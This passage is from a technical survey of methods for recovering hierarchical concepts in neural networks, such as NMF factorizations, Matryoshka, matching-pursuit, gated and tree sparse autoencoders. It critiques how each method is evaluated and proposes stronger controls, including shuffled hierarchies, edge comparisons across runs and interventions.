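For an exact factorization, however, this argument excludes every hierarchy that narrows towards the top. Scattered codes for r₁ lower-level atoms must vary in all r₁ dimensions, but the product W₂H₂ varies in at most r₂ dimensions, where r₂ is the number of upper-level atoms. So r₂ cannot be smaller than r₁. Leplat and colleagues face the same obstacle with minimum-volume NMF. Its theorem requires linearly independent atoms, and lower-level atoms cannot be independent if they are mixtures of fewer upper-level atoms. Leplat and colleagues cite experiments in which the method recovered dependent atoms from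 sufficiently sparse codes, but they describe identifiability across several levels as an intuition.

The only direct result that De Handschutter and colleagues knew of is by Malgouyres and Landsberg. It covers products in which a few parameters describe each matrix, as in a convolution. Such structure helps because most choices of Q would destroy it. Malgouyres and Landsberg give a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness without noise, and a stability guarantee with noise. But their condition relies on advanced algebraic geometry and is hard to check in practice. A researcher would also need to know the form of each layer in advance, and nobody knows this for concepts in a language model.

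The single-layer theorems cannot always be applied directly to the upper-level atoms. When each step factorizes the dictionary, the codes of these atoms are the product H₂H₁, and products of sparse nonnegative matrices tend to be denser than their factors. Leplat and colleagues give an example with three upper-level and six lower-level atoms. Each lower-level atom mixes two upper-level atoms in unequal proportions, such as (1, ω, 0), and H₂ is sufficiently scattered when ω is below ½. They also generated 1,000 random matrices H₁ with three lower-level atoms active on each of 100 inputs, and all were sufficiently scattered. But any three of the six mixtures together contain all three upper-level atoms, so H₂H₁ has no zeros and fails the condition, which requires at least two zeros for each upper-level atom.

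The effect can be severe at the scale of a language model. Suppose 40 lower-level atoms are active on each input, and each contains 5 of 50 upper-level atoms chosen at random. A given upper-level atom is then absent from only about 1.5% of inputs (0.9⁴⁰). If each lower-level atom had a single parent, it would be absent from about 45% (0.98⁴⁰). Strict trees preserve sparsity much better than hierarchies where atoms have several parents, though siblings that tend to occur together would change both numbers.

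The product of the matrices in a hierarchy can be unique even when the individual matrices are not. Seyedi, He and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Deep Multimodal Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Brain Network Analysis*, assign brain regions to communities with a matrix Ψ = W₁W₂W₃. If every community has at least one region that belongs only to that community, Ψ is unique up to reordering and rescaling, but W₁, W₂ and W₃ are not. Their three-layer model classified patients better than a one-layer version. Since one layer can represent the same Ψ, they attribute the gain to easier optimization. Better results from extra depth are therefore not evidence that the intermediate levels are real.

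### Splitting image concepts at earlier layers

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) build hierarchies for image classifiers from the top down. They take the images that a network assigns to one class, such as "parachute", cut random crops from them, and record the nonnegative activations of a late layer. They then use NMF to factorize these activations into 25 concepts. To split a concept, they select the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients for it, record those crops' activations at an earlier layer, and run NMF again. They use an earlier layer because a classifier's activations for images of the same class become more similar toward its output, so concepts that have merged in a late layer may still be separate in an earlier one.

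This method links levels through shared crops instead of a matrix product. That avoids the ambiguity of Q, but it leaves no equation that a wrong link could violate. The method would assign sub-concepts even to an indivisible concept, because there is always a top tenth of crops and NMF always returns the requested number of atoms.

Fel and colleagues tested the splits on 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people. Participants first had to find the odd one out among five crops. Experts' accuracy rose from 70.2% for concepts to 74.8% for sub-concepts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The other participants' accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). Participants then chose whether a concept or one of its sub-concepts better matched a crop that belonged to both. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time.

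These results show that people find the sub-concepts coherent. The results are weak evidence that the network organizes its concepts this way, because almost any method that groups similar crops would produce narrower clusters, and a narrower cluster usually looks like a better match. Comparing these sub-concepts with ones found by clustering the raw pixels of the same crops would be more informative.

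Fel and colleagues also ran the method on a network with random weights, where the concepts mainly reflected colour. This confirms that the concepts depend on training, but it does not test the links between levels. They acknowledge that NMF is not guaranteed to give a unique solution here, though they report little variation between runs.

### Merging groups of neurons in language models

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) work from the bottom up, applying semi-NMF to the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. They keep only the largest 1% of entries in each atom (5% for GPT-2), so an atom is a small group of neurons with positive or negative weights.

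Adding an individual atom to the activations can steer the generated text towards that atom's concept. The atoms steered better than SAE atoms in every layer tested, and often matched or beat a supervised method. The absolute scores were low, however. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept expression with fluency, the averages for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23. Three ways of initializing the method gave similar scores, but this does not establish that they produced the same atoms.

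To build a hierarchy, Shafran and colleagues factorize the activations into 400 atoms, those atoms into 200, then 100, then 50. They then adjust all levels together to minimize the overall reconstruction error. De Handschutter and Gillis showed that this kind of loss cannot determine the middle levels, so those levels must depend on the starting point and the sparsity rule. Finally, Shafran and colleagues connect each upper-level atom to the lower-level atoms with the largest coefficients and drop the weak links.

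In GPT-2 Small's activations on sentences about units of time, atoms for individual weekdays merged into atoms for the middle and end of the week, and then into one atom for days of the week. Some merging was inevitable because 50 atoms had to summarize 400, but the ranks do not determine which atoms merge. Shafran and colleagues tested this part of the result in two ways.

In the first test, on GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all seven weekday atoms raised the logits (the scores that determine token probabilities) of all seven weekdays by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the logits of other days in 40 of 42 cases. This is good evidence of a shared component plus specific ones, as in nested coding, and it does not depend on the sizes of the upper levels. It does not show whether the model also groups the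 days into a middle and an end of the week.

In a second, broader test, Shafran and colleagues built a two-level hierarchy with 500 and 200 atoms from 873 sentences about objects and their parts, such as cars and tires. They amplified each parent and child separately and measured what share of the tokens the children promoted most were also among the parent's top 50. The average was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B and 37% in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 5% and 0% when they paired parents with random lower-level atoms. They conclude that the hierarchies are properties of the activation space rather than artifacts of the decomposition.

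The control is too weak for that conclusion. If we add two unrelated atoms and call the sum their parent, amplifying the parent will promote many of the same tokens as amplifying the atoms, even though the grouping is arbitrary. If the atoms' effects on Llama's 128,000 tokens were like independent draws from a normal distribution and added up, the parent would still cover about 23% of the atoms' top tokens. The figure would be higher for atoms that strongly promote a few words. The test shows that parents resemble the children they were built from. Comparing them with parents built from random children would show whether these groupings fit the model better than arbitrary ones.

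### Decomposing one dictionary with another

A meta-SAE is an SAE whose inputs are the atoms of another SAE instead of activation vectors. It represents each atom as a sparse combination of meta-atoms, which links the levels directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) uses this method to test whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. In GPT-2 Small, an atom for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-atoms for science, famous people and Germany, among others. These are properties of Einstein more than levels of a taxonomy.

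Leask found that the atoms of large SAEs often decompose into combinations of atoms from smaller ones, so they are not indivisible. Smaller SAEs, however, are incomplete. When Leask inserted atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some could replace existing atoms, while others improved performance because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Leask concludes that researchers should either look for basic units by other methods or choose a dictionary size that suits their task. On this evidence, dictionary size determines the level of detail, although the relations between atoms may still be informative.

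Meta-SAEs could also help detect absorption. If an SAE has learned absorbed atoms such as "animal plus dog" and "animal plus cat", a small meta-dictionary would tend to find the hidden parent, because these atoms share it. However, the meta-atom would only approximate the parent, as the mean of the children does, and it could not be used to determine whether "animal" is active on a dog.

In *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the two SAEs together. The lower-level SAE reconstructs activations from models that process images and text, and the upper-level SAE reconstructs the lower-level atoms. The training loss is the lower-level SAE's loss plus a weighted upper-level loss, so training also adjusts the lower-level atoms to make them easier to group.

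Zhao and colleagues chose this design over stacking, in which a second SAE compresses the first one's codes. They prove that a smaller and sparser code cannot reproduce every possible sparse code. But this limit matters less for a hierarchy, because many codes, such as "dog" without "animal", never occur.

To evaluate the groups, they average the embeddings of the images that activate each lower-level atom most, then compute the cosine similarity between atoms with the same parent. Cascaded SAEs had the highest mean score in all 12 combinations of three models and four image datasets. For Qwen3-VL on ImageNet, they also compared several alternatives:

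| Version | Mean similarity | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gradients blocked between the levels | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Hierarchical clustering of lower-level atoms | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Stacked SAEs | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Zhao and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence that the upper level should shape the lower one. For recovering the model's own hierarchy, the same rows are a warning, because part of the similarity appears only when training can alter the atoms to fit the groups. The median of 1.00 is also suspicious, because siblings such as "truck" and "jeep" should activate on different images. A similarity this close to 1 suggests that many groups contain near-duplicates of one concept.

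The steering experiment has a better control. The researchers amplified all the atoms in a group and asked another model whether the target concept appeared in the description of an image. It did in 67.8% of cases, compared with 10.8% for random groups of the same size and 10.6% without steering. The atoms in a group therefore have a common effect on the output. But the best single atom in each group achieved 58.4% on its own, and amplifying near-duplicates together could account for the rest of the increase.

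## Sparse autoencoders with built-in hierarchies and how to test them

Several groups have changed the sparse autoencoder so that training favours a hierarchy. Each change removes some of the freedom that lets a child's atom absorb its parent's direction. We can see how much freedom remains by using the earlier example, where an unspecified animal is p, a dog is p + c₁ and a cat is p + c₂, and p, c₁ and c₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. The atoms p, c₁ + tp and c₂ + tp fit all three inputs exactly for any t from 0 (nested coding) to 1 (absorption).

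### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They put the atoms in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the input without help from the rest. For a list of prefix lengths m, the loss is

Σₘ ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m atoms)‖²

The experiments on Gemma-2-2B used 65,536 atoms and five prefixes, the shortest with 2,048 atoms. The atoms in the shortest prefix contribute to every term of the loss, so they tend to become general.

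In the three-input example, suppose the prefixes contain one atom and three atoms, with p first. The full dictionary fits exactly for every t. The first atom alone reconstructs the dog as (1 − t)p, which leaves a squared error of 1 + t², as it does for the cat. The total error is 2 + 2t², which rises from 2 for nested coding to 4 for absorption. A sparsity penalty pushes toward absorption, so the prefix term counteracts it.

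The true atoms do not minimize this loss. The best single direction for the three inputs is (1, 0.37, 0.37), a parent with some "dog" and "cat" mixed in. If we use it as the first atom and let the other two represent the residuals for the dog and the cat, the total error is 1.27 + 0.21 = 1.48, below the true atoms' loss of 2. The parent's atom then has a cosine of 0.89 with p, and the two sibling atoms have a cosine of −0.89 with each other, although c₁ and c₂ are orthogonal. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar distortion between siblings. Its Matryoshka SAEs kept planted parents separate from their children but made siblings negatively related.

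Bussmann and colleagues' test used a planted tree of 20 binary concepts in 20 dimensions, in which a child never occurred without its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parent's atom was inactive when a child was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's atom stayed active, and the atoms matched the true ones with only small errors. The test relied on two numbers that nobody knows for a real network. Both SAEs had exactly 20 atoms, the true number of concepts, and training adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity penalty to reach the true average of 1.23 active concepts per input.

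On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active atoms per token, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and BatchTopK 72%, so someone choosing by fit would have picked the SAE with more absorption. This is good evidence that the constraint reduces absorption. Bussmann and colleagues also tried networks trained only on chess and Othello games, for which researchers had already defined features of the board. The Matryoshka SAE recovered these features no better than other designs, and did slightly worse when many atoms were active. The features did not form a planted hierarchy, so the result is weak evidence about hierarchies, but it does show that the gain on first letters doesn't extend to every kind of known feature.

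### Coding the residual in turn

Costa and colleagues replace the standard SAE encoder, which computes all coefficients at once, with matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. It starts with the residual r = x, picks the atom with the largest inner product with r, subtracts that atom's contribution from r, and repeats. After each step the residual is orthogonal to the atom just picked, though not necessarily to the ones before it.

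They designed this for dictionaries in which atoms are orthogonal across levels but not necessarily within a level. This assumption is stronger than Park and colleagues' theorem supports, because it also applies to unrelated atoms at different levels.

Does the algorithm remove the ambiguity in t? For a dog input and 0 < t < 1, it picks the child's atom c₁ + tp first and the parent second. The squared error after these two steps is

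t²(1 − t)² / (1 + t²)²

which is 0.04 at t = ½ and zero only at t = 0 and t = 1. Two steps therefore rule out partial absorption, but nested coding and complete absorption both still fit perfectly. Complete absorption even needs only one step per input.

Costa and colleagues trained a matching-pursuit SAE on data from a planted tree with 11 top-level concepts, three of which had three children each. The SAE recovered the relations both within and between levels as long as siblings' directions were not too similar. At high similarity it lost both, and as similarity increased further it kept the levels apart at the expense of the relations between siblings.

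Results on real networks are less encouraging. On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best of the four designs they compared but had clearly more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. One would expect this if training often ended at t = 1. Costa and colleagues did not propose the design as a superior SAE, and they warn that a greedy algorithm may not find the best code.

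### Children that need an active parent

Muchane and colleagues impose activation implication by giving each top-level atom its own small SAE for its children, which runs only when the parent is active. This SAE works in a low-dimensional subspace, which had four dimensions for 16 possible children in their main language-model experiments.

This gate excludes complete absorption, because a parent with coefficient zero has no active children, but it allows partial absorption, because a parent's coefficient of 0.01 opens the gate as fully as a coefficient of 1. A second loss term, with weight 0.1, penalizes the error that remains when only the top-level atoms reconstruct the input. As with the Matryoshka SAE, this term favours small t but also blending the children into the parent.

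The design reconstructed Gemma 2-2B's activations better than a standard SAE and had less absorption on the first-letter task. The evidence that its hierarchy is semantic is mainly examples, such as a "marriage" atom with children for divorce, engagement and marriage. These examples are convincing, but they show only some of the thousands of groups.

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE extends the gate to several levels. A child can fire only if its parent fires, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after the first level, after the first two, and so on. Every few thousand steps, training moves child atoms that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated error per child. Atoms that keep firing keep their parents. The tree therefore depends partly on the initial assignment and on which atoms stopped firing, neither of which is a property of the network under study.

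### Tying a parent to the sum of its children

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs of increasing size together, with 2,048 to 16,384 atoms, and link each atom to a parent in the next smaller SAE. Each SAE must reconstruct the activations on its own. Every 5,000 steps, each atom takes as its parent the atom with the most similar encoder vector, except that the 20% with the weakest matches get no parent. For each family, an additional loss penalizes

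‖(parent's contribution to the reconstruction) − (sum of its children's contributions)‖²

Training also swaps the two contributions at random, so that each has to be able to stand in for the other.

Here the parent and the child describe the same part of the activation at different levels of detail, whereas in nested coding their contributions are added together. If only one child is active, the penalty is zero only when the child's contribution equals the parent's, which would leave the child with nothing specific to represent. Luo and colleagues weight the penalty at just 0.01, so the atoms can differ. The penalty pulls the parent towards the average of its children, so the method comes close to defining a parent as the mean of its children and shares the drawbacks of that convention.

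Luo and colleagues compared this forest with one they built afterwards from independently trained SAEs, using the same rule for choosing parents. Parents and children were active together more often in the jointly trained forest, and a language model judged more of its pairs to be valid hierarchies. The more frequent joint activity is weak evidence of recovery because the loss rewards it directly. When the penalty was removed, the mismatch between a parent's activity and its children's rose from 21.3 to 29.7. The language model's judgement is more independent of the loss, but it only measures whether a pair makes sense to a reader of text.

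They also report that several measures of similarity between atoms work about equally well. These measures may all produce the same forest, or they may produce different forests that score equally well. Comparing the links in the forests would show which is the case.

### When activation implication finds the wrong parent

Cao and colleagues argue that activation implication is necessary for a parent–child pair but not sufficient. They give two counterexamples, both discussed earlier. One atom was active on 20% of tokens and qualified as the parent of most interpretable atoms. Another atom, for "time", gained a child for political words because the "time" atom fired weakly on those words.

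To exclude such pairs, they add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear classifier to detect the inputs on which the child's atom is active, and treat its weight vector d*, scaled to length one, as the child's true direction. The score of a pair is

min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

where d_c and d_p are the child's and the parent's atoms. Both must point partly along d* for the score to be high. The condition rejects both counterexamples. On its own, though, it makes mistakes of the opposite kind. For a "Monday" atom, it ranked an atom for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" above the real parent. Activation implication excludes the prefix atom, which is not general enough, so the two conditions work best together.

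They do not determine t. If the classifier finds the direction of p + c₁, the parent's cosine with it is 0.71. The child's cosine rises from 0.71 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1, so the smaller of the two is always 0.71, and nested coding and absorption get the same score under this condition. The classifier may instead find a direction close to c₁, since it should rely mostly on c₁ to separate dogs from other animals. The true parent would then score poorly.

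Cao and colleagues offer a proof that the Tree SAE's loss leads to high scores, except when the parent's atom learns the child concept directly. For a single child concept with direction d*, they show that training leads either to this outcome or to both atoms aligning with d*. The exception has the lower loss. If the parent's atom equals d* and the child's atom does nothing, the error is zero at both levels, whereas two orthogonal atoms that share d* equally leave an error of 0.5 at the first level. One parent atom can't equal the directions of several different children, which presumably prevents this outcome in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

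On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE produced considerably more pairs that met both conditions than TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs did, but some pairs in its tree still violated the reconstruction condition.

### Two networks with the same activations

| Design | Main constraint | What it disfavours or excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, by Bussmann and colleagues | The first atoms must reconstruct alone | Absorption | How much of the children the parent's atom contains |
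| Matching pursuit, by Costa and colleagues | Atoms code the residual in turn | Partial absorption | The choice between nested coding and complete absorption |
| Gated experts, by Muchane and colleagues | A child needs an active parent | Complete absorption | Partial absorption |
| Joint forest, by Luo and colleagues | A parent's contribution matches its children's sum | Parents that differ greatly from their children | Whether the network stores the parent separately |
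| Tree SAE, by Cao and colleagues | A gate, and reconstruction at every level | Complete absorption and many unrelated parents | Partial absorption, and which child goes with which parent |

All of these constraints can select one decomposition where an ordinary SAE's loss would favor absorption or be equal for several decompositions. But the selected decomposition may not be the one the network uses. A network that adds separate "animal" and "dog" directions can produce the same activations as one that stores "dog" as a single direction overlapping with "animal". Each of these SAEs would give the same decomposition for both networks, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

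All the planted-tree tests above assume that the true coding is nested, so any design biased toward nested coding has an advantage. The tests are useful for showing that a design fails even when its assumption holds, but they cannot show that the assumption holds in a language model.

### An evaluation of six designs

Grandien and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison so far. Besides activation implication, they require that individual concepts be interpretable, that children be more specific than their parents, and that siblings be similar. They also require that a parent usually be at least as strongly active as its child, that an active parent often have an active child, and that a parent's activation strength rise with its children's.

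They measured these without human labels. For example, they called a child more specific than its parent if the images that activate the child are more alike than those that activate the parent. They tested an ordinary TopK SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE, Muchane and colleagues' gated design, a design with different sparsity penalties for different groups of atoms, and two Matryoshka SAEs. One Matryoshka SAE nests dictionaries, as Bussmann and colleagues' does, and the other nests the number of active atoms. They trained all six on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B.

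Only the gated design has an explicit hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues drew an edge wherever the parent was active on at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by strength. They then removed small isolated groups and any atom with very many children, which discards parents like the one that was active on 20% of tokens. Because they chose edges by activation implication, high scores on that requirement are not evidence for the hierarchy.

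Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. On CLIP, the Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active atoms had 1,147 concepts at the third level or deeper. The ordinary TopK SAE had 80, and no other design had more than about three. The matching-pursuit SAE produced an empty graph on CLIP, probably because subtracting each chosen atom makes the SAE less likely to pick a similar one. About a third of the TopK SAE's atoms formed a graph with specific children and similar siblings, although it wasn't trained to form a hierarchy.

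The gated design produced the least meaningful hierarchies. Its parents and children were active together as intended, but by the specificity measure its children were almost always more general than their parents, and many had no clear interpretation. This conflicts with Muchane and colleagues' examples from language models. The difference between images and text, or the training settings, may partly explain the conflict. The result still shows that a gate can enforce the activity pattern of a hierarchy without making children more specific in meaning than their parents.

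In one of the better-looking hierarchies, from CLIP, a concept for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A taxonomist would reject this group, but CLIP learned from captions, in which these things share a word, so the group may accurately describe CLIP's concepts. How sensible a group looks therefore doesn't reliably show whether a method has recovered the model's concepts.

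### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent stays active on the child's inputs but tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. Matryoshka training and the gate both reduced the hard form but left the soft form in place.

Partial absorption would produce this pattern. Let a and b be the true strengths of the parent and the child when both are present. The parent's coefficient is then a − tb, and its covariance with the child's coefficient is

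Cov(a, b) − t · Var(b)

so a larger t makes the relationship weaker and eventually negative. But a weak correlation does not prove that t is large, because a and b may be unrelated in the network. A text can be strongly about dogs without being strongly about animals in general.

A design could also improve on both measures without recovering anything more about the network. Peng and colleagues' substitution adds λ times the child's coefficient to the parent's and adjusts the child's atom to match, which strengthens the correlation and makes the parent look more dominant. With λ = 1 and orthogonal atoms of equal length, the parent needs to be only 0.41 times as strong as the child before the substitution to count as dominant afterwards, even if we rescale the child's new atom to its old length. Soft absorption is a useful warning sign, but its absence is weak evidence that a design has recovered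 more about the network.

### Comparing edges instead of counting them

Grandien and colleagues trained each SAE with three random seeds and found that the graphs had similar sizes. The TopK graphs on CLIP had an average of 2,120 concepts (standard deviation 42) and 3,011 edges (standard deviation 77). They conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to training.

The graph sizes don't support this conclusion, because two graphs with the same number of edges may have no edge in common. For example, the gated design's graph had 5,776 edges for every seed because the architecture always has 361 parents with 16 children each. Shuffling all the children among the parents wouldn't change that count.

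A better test compares the edges. After matching the atoms of two runs one-to-one, we count an edge as recurring only if its parent and child both have partners in the other run and those partners are also parent and child. For the gated design, two random assignments of the same children would agree on about 16 edges, so agreement well above that would suggest more than chance. Unstable atoms limit how many edges can recur. If 42% of atoms recur between runs, as Paulo and Belrose found for a flat SAE, and parents and children recur independently, then only about 18% of edges have both ends matched.

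The same comparison is possible across dictionary sizes, but it is fairer to check whether "bird" is still an ancestor of "rooster" than whether a direct edge connects them. A larger dictionary may add "chicken" between the two, which removes the direct edge from a graph that keeps only the shortest links. No such comparison of edges has been published for any of these five designs. Agreement is necessary for showing that a hierarchy is correct, but even perfect agreement would not be sufficient, because all runs share the same bias.

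### Harder planted trees and shuffled controls

Planted data could resemble real activations much more closely than they do now. Costa and colleagues varied how similar the siblings' directions were, but several other difficulties from earlier sections are missing from these tests:

- Parents whose strength varies and is sometimes too faint to detect.
- Siblings that usually exclude each other but sometimes occur together.
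- Rare exceptions, in which a child occurs without its parent.
- A few common concepts and many rare ones, with more concepts than dimensions.
- An SAE with the wrong number of atoms and the wrong sparsity.

The score should cover edges and the parent's coefficients as well as directions. It would also help to test methods on synthetic data in which concepts are correlated but none implies another. Any edges a method reports there are false, so counting them gives an error rate.

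For real networks, a shuffled hierarchy can serve a similar purpose. We keep the trained atoms, randomly reassign the children among parents that are active about equally often, and recompute every score. The frequencies must match because a parent that is nearly always active passes the activation test with almost any child. Grandien and colleagues' random references show why such baselines are needed. On CLIP, the average similarity between any two atoms was 0.85 in the gated design and about 0.6 in most of the others, so similarity between siblings is much weaker evidence for a hierarchy in the gated design.

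Shuffling after training is not enough for the gated designs, since training has already adapted each child to its parent. A stricter control would train an SAE with a random tree fixed from the start. If it fits as well as the SAE with the learned tree and its families look as coherent, the coherence comes from the gate. If it does clearly worse, the learned tree reflects something in the activations, although that could still be co-occurrence in the text.

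### Intervening on parent and child

Interventions can provide information that activations lack, because their effects depend on how later layers use a direction. Suppose later layers detect "animal" along p and "dog" along c₁. Subtracting a proposed child atom c₁ + tp from a dog's activation vector, p + c₁, leaves (1 − t)p. This removes the network's response to "dog" and reduces its response to "animal" by the fraction t. A researcher could try several values of t to find the atom that removes "dog" and leaves "animal" intact.

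Another test is to subtract the parent direction p. If "dog" has its own direction, the network's predictions that distinguish dogs from cats should survive, while those common to all animals fade. If later layers instead read "dog" along p + c₁, removing p halves that response, which suggests that the network does not represent the two concepts separately. These expected results are clearest if the later layers respond linearly. They may also fail to appear because the network has probably never encountered a dog that is not an animal.

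Passing such a test would still not show that a hierarchy is unique. One of the small networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* computed XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) with two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation consisted of an algorithm made of logic gates and a mapping from its intermediate steps to neurons. The researchers tested an explanation by changing an intermediate step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and checking whether the outputs still agreed.

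They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm, that passed every intervention and could not be simplified further. They also searched in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. These are toy networks, and language models may be different, but anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at scale needs to provide evidence. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits.

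*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. This suggests that a test of whether "animal" sits above "dog" in a hierarchy should cover many outputs, from what the animal eats to what sound it makes. The test should also apply the same interventions to rival trees. The paper also recommends a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. The SAE hierarchies in this section would not meet that standard yet, since each leaves part of the activation unexplained.
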